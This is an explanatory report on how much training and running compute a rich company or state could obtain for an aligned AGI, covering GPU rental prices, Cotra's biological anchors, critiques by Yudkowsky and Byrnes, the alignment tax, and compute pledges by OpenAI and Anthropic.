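# How much compute could a well-resourced actor obtain to build an aligned AGI?

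## How money becomes training compute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Researchers define the threshold differently, which is one reason their estimates of AGI's cost differ. An AGI is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers intend and accepts human correction. Building such a system would take a very large amount of compute, meaning the processing that computer chips do. How much compute a rich and determined company or state could obtain depends on how much money it can raise, what that money buys, and how soon.

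Most estimates rest on the incentive assumption that AGI would be so valuable that some actor will raise and spend close to whatever AGI requires. This assumption concerns willingness to spend, the most an actor would pay for compute if the hardware were available. An actor's compute budget, the money it can commit to compute in a stated period, may be much smaller, because lenders, shareholders or legislatures have to agree first. Chips, electricity or time can also run out before money does. Whichever input runs out first is the binding constraint, which determines the largest training run the actor can carry out.

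### From dollars to operations

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it to improve its outputs. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. Chip makers measure speed in FLOP per second. Analysts usually compare chips with the H100, an AI chip (or GPU) that Nvidia released in 2022, which has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. They often convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed.

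Since many developers rent their chips by the hour, a budget converts into FLOP with one line of arithmetic:

C = (B / p) × 3600 × F × u

B is the budget, p the price of one chip for one hour, F the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and u the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Utilisation is always well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Dividing B by p gives chip-hours, and multiplying by 3600 converts these to chip-seconds.

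At $2 per H100-hour, $1 billion would buy 500 million chip-hours, or 1.8 × 10¹² chip-seconds. The chips would do 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations at full speed, or about 7 × 10²⁶ at 40% utilisation.

*GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists H100 contract prices of $1.80 to $2.10 an hour for the first half of 2025, so the example's $2 was a fair figure then. By late 2026 it was too low. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November. At that price, $1 billion buys about 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third less than in the example.

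Even one type of chip has no single market price. In mid-October, EconoTimes reported a much higher price for advertised rentals than for completed ones in *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and warned that the two figures rest on different data. One-year contracts tracked by SemiAnalysis in *The Great GPU Shortage* had cost less in the spring than either of those figures. The table applies the formula to each price at 40% utilisation.

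| H100 price | Dollars per chip-hour | FLOP for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Round figure in the example | 2.00 | 7.2 × 10²⁶ |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | 2.35 | 6.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 | 2.74 | 5.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Implied rental price, November 2026 | 2.95 | 4.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Advertised rates, October 2026 | 3.53 | 4.1 × 10²⁶ |

The length of the commitment matters more than any of these differences. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion to build and can earn $40 billion a year. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared that revenue figure with contracts disclosed by data centre companies. Customers who committed for three to six months paid about that rate, $40 million per megawatt per year, while five-year contracts worked out at $9.7 million to $18.7 million. The newsletter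 calculated these rates from company filings, and the contracts may differ in what they include, but such differences probably don't account for a gap of two to four times. A state or a giant company that can sign for five years gets far more compute for each dollar of annual spending than a start-up that can only commit for a few months.

Newer chips do not necessarily provide more compute per dollar. EconoTimes listed Nvidia's B200, a later model than the H100, at $9.52 an hour in the same November reading, 3.2 times the H100's price. A developer gets more for the same money by renting B200s only if each does more than 3.2 times as much useful work per hour as an H100.

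The 40% assumed for utilisation is somewhat high. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the same formula to calculate cost. It assumes 15% to 35% utilisation for the main phase of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. For reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the results, it assumes 5% to 20% in the main text and even less in the appendix, because the model spends much of that phase generating answers, which chips do less efficiently. These figures are for the H800, a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower connections, so an H100 should do somewhat better. Still, at $2.95 an hour and 10% utilisation, $1 billion buys only 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Some developers can get more by training in a coarser 8-bit number format, for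 which Denain and Wu raised F by about half. Any estimate of how many FLOP $1 billion buys is therefore accurate only to within a factor of a few, and should include a date.

### Four meanings of "cost"

People who ask what a model cost may have any of four sums in mind.

The smallest of the four sums is the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model. Development compute also includes the months of smaller experiments before that run, failed attempts, models that the company never releases, and the generation of synthetic data (training text that other models write). A company's whole compute bill adds the cost of running its finished models for customers. For this total, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a figure of nearly $10 billion for Anthropic's compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The last sum is the capital expenditure, or spending on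 long-lived assets, needed to build the data centre. It covers the chips, buildings and power supply, which somebody must pay for before anyone can rent computing time. Huang's $50 billion per gigawatt is a figure of this kind.

A company's total spending on development compute can be about ten times what it spends on final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models, including GPT-4.5. Denain and Wu later found that final runs also accounted for a minority of such spending at two much smaller Chinese companies.

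A company with $600 million to spend could have paid for the final training runs of OpenAI's 2024 models if it had been told exactly what to run, but not for the research needed to find that out. Companies that follow the leaders get some of that research free, from publications and rumours or by training on the leaders' outputs. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs. Their evidence is thin because it covers only three companies, two of them followers, and only one follower clearly fits the prediction. Whoever builds AGI first will have nobody to copy and should expect to pay for development compute in full, while a later builder might pay much less.

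The tenfold ratio measures spending. Denain and Wu caution that the ratio in FLOP is probably smaller, since experiments leave chips idle more often than a carefully prepared final run does. If the compute that OpenAI bought for other work, at $4.5 billion, ran at half the utilisation of the final runs, it would have produced 4.5 times as many FLOP as they did. Total development compute, including the final runs, would then be 5.5 times that of the final runs alone, rather than ten times.

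That brings it closer to an older estimate in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which put development compute at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. The older estimate was based on what was known about GPT-3 and two other language models of its generation, and about computing at Meta. Some of the remaining gap is probably because the Epoch AI figure covers a whole company's research, while the older one covers the work behind a single model.

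Cottier and colleagues estimated that the final training run of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, cost $40 million in hardware wear and energy. Acquiring the hardware cost about $800 million. The lower figure applies to an owner who keeps the chips busy before and after the run, since the run then accounts for only a few months of their use. A newcomer who cannot rent the hardware needs the $800 million up front and bears the risk that the chips will sit idle afterwards.

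### What the largest runs have cost

Cottier and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Stanford University, wrote the standard history of these costs up to the end of 2023. They used more than one method to estimate the costs of 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it was released.

Their preferred method charges a run for the value that the hardware loses while the run occupies it. Chips lose value mainly because better ones come out. The authors set the rate at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after twelve months. The cost of a run is then approximately

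start value per chip × (chip-hours / 8760) × 0.32

where 8760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10. A chip worth $30,000 at the start of a run loses about $1.10 an hour on this reckoning. The authors count servers and networking as part of the hardware, and add energy separately.

A simpler method multiplies chip-hours by the rental price, as the formula at the start of this section does. Its cost estimates are about twice as high on average. The authors think these are too high for most leading models, because the developers own their chips or have private deals with a cloud company. For four models, they also estimated the full cost of development, including staff. Researchers' salaries and equity made up 29% to 49% of the total, and energy only 2% to 6%. A conversion from budget to FLOP that leaves out staff will overstate how much compute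 the budget can buy, unless the budget is for compute alone.

By the preferred method, the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using rental prices instead gave a factor of 2.5. The two methods give different costs for individual models but similar growth rates, so the growth rate is the more reliable result. Starting from GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and cost $40 million, the paper projected that growth of 2.4 times a year would bring the cost to about $1 billion by the start of 2027. It also noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected runs costing nearly that much as early as 2024.

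The most recent estimate comes from Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which tracks the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database month by month, using the same method and 2023 dollars. By July 2026 the record was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. The record had therefore doubled about every year for three years and four months, whereas growth of 2.4 times a year would have increased it about eighteenfold. On this evidence the forecast looks somewhat early. But the database has cost estimates for only some models, so it may be missing a costlier run. The estimate also depends on how cost is defined. At rental prices the same run might cost twice as much, which is not far from a billion dollars.

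Whether the trend continues depends partly on the incentive assumption holding for investors. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), a summary by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues of their paper, names investment as a key potential bottleneck, alongside power supply, because developers will find it hard to raise the capital unless investors believe that the returns justify it.

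### The wait between paying and training

The formula has no term for time, so it would allow a developer to spend $10 billion running a handful of chips for centuries. But a training run has a longest sensible duration, because chips and training methods keep improving and a run that starts too early is stuck with older ones.

Epoch AI puts the limit on the length of a training run at about nine months. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run of L years gathers compute in proportion to L, but it has to start L years before the date, with the chips and methods of that time. If progress multiplies the value of a dollar of compute by e^g each year, the result is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that better methods contribute a factor of 3 a year and better hardware a factor of 1.35. That makes g about 1.4 and L about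 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a range of 6 to 14 months. Actual runs have grown longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and on that trend they would reach the limit around 2027. After that, a developer who wants a bigger run needs more chips at once.

At $2 per chip-hour, $10 billion buys 5 billion chip-hours. To use those in 8.6 months, a developer would need about 800,000 H100s running at once, more than the roughly 550,000 that Nvidia expected to ship in all of 2023.

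*Largest AI model (in terms of compute) in 2 years*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from that year, estimates how large a training run someone could complete within two years of spending $10 billion on AI hardware. Its author, a hardware engineer with no experience of AI hardware, wrote it in a little over ten hours as a test for a research job. The estimate relies heavily on an Epoch AI calculation for GPT-4, and the author asks readers to treat the ranges with caution.

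The author estimated that the money would buy 100,000 to 200,000 H100s, at the then-current price of $400,000 to $500,000 for a server with eight of them. No supplier keeps that many in stock, so delivery would take many months. Engineers would also need to learn how to make so many chips work together, at around ten times the scale of GPT-4's training, but they could do much of this work while the chips arrived. The author still expected about a year to pass before the final run could start, which leaves about a year for the run itself.

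The author estimated the size of the run by scaling up from GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The new run would last 2.5 to 3 times as long and use ten times as many chips, each three times as fast. Utilisation would be half as high, at 20%, but the 8-bit format would add a factor of 1.5. Together, these changes multiply GPT-4's compute by roughly 50, to about 10²⁷ FLOP. The lower bound is 3 × 10²⁶. The upper bound is given as 5 × 10²⁷ in one place and 4 × 10²⁷ in another, which suggests that it is rough. The central figure is consistent with a separate calculation, in which 150,000 H100s running for a year at 20% utilisation, without any gain from the 8-bit format, perform 9.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

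At $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, the rental formula gives 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the same $10 billion, seven times the purchase estimate. That estimate assumes half the utilisation, which accounts for a factor of two. Most of the rest arises because the buyer pays upfront for chips that will work for years but can use them for only one year before the deadline. The buyer still owns the chips when the run ends, so the money is not wasted. But an actor who wants the largest possible run by a certain date gets much less compute from buying chips than the hourly rental price suggests.

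How long the wait lasts depends on the market, which changed within months in 2026. Early in the year, a customer without a contract could hardly find chips. SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU and that those who held it would not give it up. The price of a one-year H100 contract had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that rental prices rose over 2026 as a whole, while the prices that AI companies charge their own customers fell sharply. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. A buyer with $10 billion would have had to wait in February but could probably have negotiated by the end of November.

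## How much compute an aligned AGI might need

As of late 2026, nobody had built an AGI by the stricter definitions, so every estimate of the compute required is an extrapolation. The published estimates differ by more than a university's budget differs from a superpower's.

Some estimates are also for training compute, which the developer uses once, while others are for running compute, which the finished system uses as it works. Running compute is measured in FLOP per second, and the amount available determines how many copies the owner can run at once. A system can take a very large amount of compute to train and still need little to run.

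### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known estimate of the training requirement comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI summarizes the report's definition of transformative AI (TAI) as a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies of it were run. Cotra estimated how many FLOP it would take to train such a model with 2020 algorithms, and separately forecast how much developers would spend.

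The human brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra looked for biological quantities that might approximate the compute needed to train an AGI. She chose six, which she called anchors.

Cotra calculated two of the anchors by counting operations. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while a child grows up, which is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds (32 years), or 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because AI models learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3's training text, for example, amounted to roughly 100 lifetimes of reading. The evolution anchor is the computation done by all the nervous systems that preceded ours. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a tiny worm, at 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time for 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

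For the other four anchors she started from the speed of the brain and worked out how much training a model of that size would need:

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. N is the number of such stretches of experience the model has to learn from. N grows with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) raised to a power of about 0.8.

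Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain. She used the fairly stable ratio of operations to parameters in existing networks to derive a parameter count of 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. Her biggest source of uncertainty was H, the horizon length. A model that learns to answer customer service calls can get useful feedback within seconds or minutes. Learning to master a new profession might require feedback over years, since evolution selected for that sort of ability across generations. She therefore used three neural network anchors, with horizons centred on 32 seconds, about 9 hours and about a year.

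The genome anchor uses the same horizon of a year or more but assumes only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome. It is based on the idea that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than whole brains, and that researchers might be able to do the same.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
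| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | no estimate | 10% |

The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and each has a wide distribution around it. With the weights applied, the middle of the combined distribution is around 10³⁴ or 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra called the weights debatable and dependent on intuition, and a small change in assumptions can greatly alter the answer. In one simple model of how training might mix short and long skills, a fraction q of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 lengthens the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which raises the compute requirement about 150,000-fold.

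Cotra also used a version of the incentive assumption in reverse, to rule out or discount low compute requirements. AlphaStar, a game-playing system, used about 10²³ FLOP, the most of any training run in 2019, and cost around $1 million. If that much compute, or a few hundred times more, were enough for a transformative model, some rich company would probably have trained one by then. She therefore gave no weight to requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the weight on those up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸. The inference works only if those companies would have known how to use the compute, which the main critic of the method doubts.

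### Why biology may be the wrong guide

Yudkowsky (2021) argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that brains and AIs use computation too differently for one to be a guide to the other. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone can see that chips and neurons use energy differently. He thinks comparing their use of computation seems reasonable only because people don't understand how the brain uses it or how a future AGI would.

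Yudkowsky thinks that the hardware requirement falls as people learn more about building minds. Forecasting it would take a graph of that knowledge over time and another of how much hardware each level of knowledge requires, and neither can be derived from biology. His main example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in the 1980s that the brain performs 10 trillion operations a second and predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when computers of that speed would be available.

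This objection does less damage to the top of Cotra's range. Evolution produced intelligence with no understanding at all, so it is reasonable to think that 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough, and she put 90% on that or something cheaper. But a limit of 10⁴¹ FLOP is no help to anyone planning a budget. The part of the distribution that a planner would want to use is the middle, and there the objection has its full force.​

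*Open Thread 422* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, relays a narrower criticism in the same direction from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, about how Cotra judged the efficiency of AI relative to the brain. Her reference points included dialysis machines compared with kidneys, solar panels compared with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a computer chip. Most of these would have produced much the same estimate twenty years earlier or later. If so, her figures for "2020 algorithms" contain little information about the algorithms of 2020, which are what matter on Yudkowsky's account.

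### The anchors in 2026 terms

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, says Cotra's forecast was too late mostly because it underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra expected better methods to reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.3 a year, while Epoch AI later estimated a factor of 3. Over six years, those rates compound to factors of about 5 and 729. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classification, an easy task where methods improved more slowly than at the frontier.

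Dividing Cotra's medians by 729 gives rough requirements for 2026. The short-horizon figure falls to 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which would cost about $28 billion at the late-November rental price and 40% utilisation. Finishing within Epoch AI's nine-month limit would take about 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI puts Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, so two such sites would almost be enough. The genome anchor's requirement would cost about $8 trillion. The medium-horizon anchor's, to which Cotra gave the most weight, would cost about $84 trillion, approaching a year's output of the world economy. Using one discount for every anchor is crude, since Cotra expected progress to run out at a different point for each. Still, whether anyone could afford to build AGI depends largely on which anchor is most accurate.

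The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is for Grok 4, xAI's July 2025 model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Leading developers rarely publish such figures, but Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. On that trend, the largest run of late 2026 would be near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and 10²⁷ is a reasonable lower guess. After six years of algorithmic progress, that range is equivalent to between 7 × 10²⁹ and 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Developers have therefore far exceeded the lifetime median and are a factor of 3 to 14 below the short-horizon median. If both trends continue, they will pass the short-horizon median in 2027.

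Alexander seems too quick to consider the short-horizon anchor ruled out. His reason is that models can do most tasks that take people seconds and were, in February 2026, close to handling tasks that take a day. But the tests he cites measure how long a task the finished model can complete, while Cotra's horizon describes how much experience a model needs for each lesson in training. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next word and now do a day's work are, if anything, evidence that short lessons carry over to long tasks.

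Training compute is also a less reliable yardstick than it was in 2020. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each earlier GPT model was about a hundred times larger than the last, and that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of initial training to continue the pattern, but OpenAI broke it. Yudkowsky's argument would lead one to expect a better model that doesn't need the usual increase in compute, although Alexander sees no change so far large enough to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind.

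### A gaming PC or a million chips

Estimates of the compute needed to run an AGI vary just as widely. At the low end, Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could run an AGI at human speed. He requires the AGI to be as good at inventing new science as the mathematician John von Neumann, but he also assumes that people have known how to build AGI for about three years and have spent that time making it efficient.

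Byrnes allows one operation for each of the 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals that pass through the brain's synapses each second, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about what the PC's graphics card can do. He thinks the true requirement is much lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, because a program that uses the brain's methods need not imitate its neurons. A laptop, for example, can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Byrnes acknowledges that he gives no justification for the factor of 100.

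Memory may be the weaker part of the case. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory he assumed the card had. He raised this limit to 100 gigabytes in 2024, after a reader reminded him of people who have memorised thousands of books. That much would not fit on the card, but he kept his headline probabilities.

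Yudkowsky thinks much less compute might be enough. Byrnes quotes him as saying that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, and that human researchers, given a hundred or a thousand years, might get AGI to run on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes found no written argument for either claim and doubts the one about the 286, which can address only 16 megabytes of memory.

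*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, at least a million times Byrnes's figure. The table converts the estimates to rental costs at $2.95 per H100-hour, assuming that the chips run at full speed. It also includes the median forecast of 108 people on the prediction site Metaculus, which Byrnes cites, for the compute an AGI will need five years after the first one.

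| Estimate | FLOP per second | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, upper bound for a mature AGI | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | $0.30 |
| Cotra, transformative model | 10¹⁶ | 10 | $30 |
| Metaculus forecasters | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 300 | $885 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, human brain | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 100,000 to 1 million | $295,000 to $2.95 million |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count an AGI as transformative only if it can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They multiply the probabilities of ten steps, including finding the algorithms (60%), building cheap and capable robots (60%) and avoiding derailment by war (70%), and arrive at an overall probability of 0.4%. The lowest probability, 16%, is for getting the running cost below $25 an hour. They think hardware was about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain and would improve by no more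 than two. An AGI would therefore have to use about a thousandth of the computation they attribute to a brain. They are 80% confident that the requirement lies within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, in either direction. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance of at least a thousandfold saving is 17%, close to their 16%.

Centring the same curve on Cotra's 10¹⁶ raises the probability of this step to about two thirds, but the joint probability only to 1.7%. The joint probability would stay below 4% even if producing enough chips and power were also certain. Their conclusion therefore depends more on the other steps, and on multiplying so many of them, than on compute. They concede that a framework of this kind is almost bound to produce low odds.

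Present models use far less than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A language model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. A hypothetical model with a trillion active parameters, writing 50 tokens a second, which is faster than anyone can type, would use 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the same as Byrnes's upper bound. Developers keep the sizes of their leading models secret, but it is not plausible that those models use a million times more compute than this. Epoch AI finds that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. The evidence so far therefore favours the low view of how much compute an AGI needs to run.

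How much compute an AGI would need remains unsettled, because existing models still fall short of AGI on some tests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a trial from November 2026 in which researchers gave six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from their own organisation. None met the researchers' standard for an employee. Closing the gap might take much more compute, or only a better method.

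### How running compute relates to training compute

Even if Byrnes is right about the gaming PC, training an AGI could still take a lot of compute. He compares the compute needed to train a system with the compute needed to run it for a year. For a person, the ratio is about 20, since a competent 20-year-old engineer has had 20 years of brain activity. For AI, he cites an estimated ratio of several hundred million from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

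If an AGI needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run, a ratio of 20 means that training takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than GPT-3 used, and costs about $130,000 at the late-November price. A ratio of 300 million means that training takes about 10³⁰ FLOP and costs about $2 trillion. Depending on the ratio, a university group could train such an AGI, or training it would strain the budget of the United States.

The hypothetical trillion-parameter model falls in between, with a ratio of about 300,000 if its training took 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers in 2026 are using more than 15,000 times the compute that Byrnes's lower ratio implies, so they have not found anything as efficient as he thinks possible. His leading reason why he might be wrong was that researchers would miss some important principle that the brain uses and make up for it with scale. Even if an aligned AGI could be built with little compute, that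 may not help the first builder, who has to use the method available at the time.

### The alignment tax

All of these figures are for a capable system, aligned or not. They don't include the alignment tax, which is whatever extra is needed to make the system aligned. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave the term its usual meaning in a 2019 talk, *Current Work in AI Alignment*. He argued that developers would generally prefer an aligned system but may have to sacrifice something to get it, and he defined the tax as the size of that sacrifice. He distinguished research that reduces the tax from efforts to get developers to accept it.

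Aligning a model can take extra compute or time, or make the model perform worse. OpenAI measured the extra compute and the loss in performance when it trained GPT-3 to follow instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The most compute-intensive stage of this extra training used less than 2% of the compute that had gone into GPT-3 itself. The training also made the model worse on several standard language tests, though the researchers reduced this loss by mixing in some of the original training data. Human raters still preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters that had received this training to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

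Lost performance can be measured as the extra compute needed to make up for it. If an aligned model is only as capable as an unaligned one trained with half the compute, the developer needs twice as much compute to match an unaligned model. Delay is harder to measure this way, because how much it sets the developer back depends on what rivals do in the meantime.

### What developers have committed

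OpenAI made the best-known pledge of compute in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it promised 20% of the compute it had secured by that date to a new team, which was to work out within four years how to align systems much smarter than people. The promise was smaller than it sounds because the amount was fixed, while OpenAI's compute spending has tripled each year, according to Epoch AI. If the company had spread the 20% evenly over four years, the team's annual share would have fallen from 5% of the 2023 level to about 0.2% of the 2026 level.

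By most accounts the team did not get even that. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. The same month, *Fortune* cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing the 20%.

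On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the main phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

Six weeks of Anthropic's compute bill, which was running at close to $40 billion a year, comes to about $4.6 billion. That is an upper bound on the compute cost of the delay, because the company would lose that much only if every chip it pays for stood idle, and it continued to serve customers and do smaller-scale research. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's spending in 2025 has $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for serving customers. In the same proportions, research and training would account for $2.8 billion of the six weeks' bill. If final training runs take a tenth of that, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the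 delay frees about $280 million of compute. The share could well be higher in weeks when a large run is under way, but Anthropic can also use those chips for other work, so the net compute cost may be close to nothing.

The larger drawback is probably the later release and any business lost to competitors in the meantime. The benefit may also be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

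### Why alignment has no price yet

OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's six weeks were decisions about how much to offer, and neither company presented its figure as what a known solution would require. To say how much alignment requires, someone would need a method that works and a way to confirm that it has worked. OpenAI could give a figure of less than 2% for GPT-3 because it had both a training procedure and people who could read the answers and judge them. People cannot judge a system's work this way once it exceeds their understanding, and there is no agreed substitute.

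The candidates would need very different amounts of extra compute. If choosing training data carefully were enough, the extra compute might be negligible. If developers had to run a second model of similar size to check everything the first one does, running the system would take roughly twice as much compute. If the only reliable approach ruled out the most efficient way of training, developers could need ten or a hundred times as much compute. It is also possible that no method works at the required level of capability, in which case no amount of compute would produce an aligned AGI.

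Most of these additional compute requirements are small compared with Cotra's thirteen orders of magnitude. A 20% increase would add less than a tenth of one order of magnitude, and even a tenfold increase would add only one. An increase matters much more to an actor who can barely afford the training run, since doubling the $28 billion short-horizon estimate would make it unaffordable for many who could have paid the original sum. Money would help least if alignment still required research in which each result depends on the one before, because extra chips would do little to speed it up.

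## The biological anchors forecast of spending, and how it fared

Cotra's 2020 report also forecast how much developers would spend on their largest training run each year. This was an early attempt to put dollar figures on the incentive assumption, and enough time has passed to check its first few years. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra's reasoning on spending at length and compares it with forecasts made two years later by a large group of people.

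### From $1 billion to $100 billion

Cotra expected the most expensive final training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, in 2020 dollars. AlphaStar had cost about $1 million in 2019, so spending had to grow a thousandfold. That takes ten doublings, or five years at one doubling every six months. She thought this rate was consistent with recent growth and with the resources of companies like Google. She believed excitement about AI was already strong enough for several companies to pay a few hundred million dollars for a run, even if it produced little beyond promising research results.

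For the years after 2025, Cotra instead asked how much more a company that had already paid for a $1 billion run would be willing and able to spend if it saw a chance to train a transformative model. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each held more than $50 billion. Large technology companies had market values of around ten times their cash, close to $1 trillion. Cotra guessed that such a company could borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for the project, adding $100 billion to $500 billion. If AI kept improving, these companies would also grow faster than the economy. She concluded that one of them could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the project by about 2040.

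Only part of that money would pay for the final run. Cotra expected the whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, to cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final run's compute. She settled on $100 billion for the final run in 2040.

Spending that grows from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years doubles every 2.3 years, which Cotra rounded to "about two years". Hadshar gives the doubling time used in Cotra's model as 2.5 years, and says Cotra confirmed that it made sense to apply this figure from 2025 onwards. The longer figure may allow for the slowdown that Cotra expected as spending approached its ceiling.

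### The ceiling of 1% of GDP

Cotra assumed that no single training run would cost more than about 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Once spending reached that level, it would grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year. She based the ceiling on two American megaprojects: the Manhattan Project, which cost 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost 3.6% over its four peak years. They are evidence that a rich country will spend a few percent of a year's output on a single technical goal it considers important enough.

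Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP is less cautious than it looks, because it covers only the compute for one run, while the percentages for the Manhattan Project and Apollo cover entire projects. She multiplies the cost of a run by 2 to 10 to get the cost of the whole project, so a project with a run at the ceiling would cost 2% to 10% of a year's GDP. The lower end is close to the Manhattan Project, and the upper end is nearly three times Apollo.

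Cotra based the ceiling on national GDP rather than world output, although the companies involved sell to the whole world. She expected coordination to be weaker across the world than within something the size of a nation, so she would have wanted a lower percentage if she had used world output. National GDP also offered more precedents. The choice makes a modest difference. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so a ceiling of 1% of world output would be four times as high, and spending that doubles every two years would take a little over four years longer to reach it.

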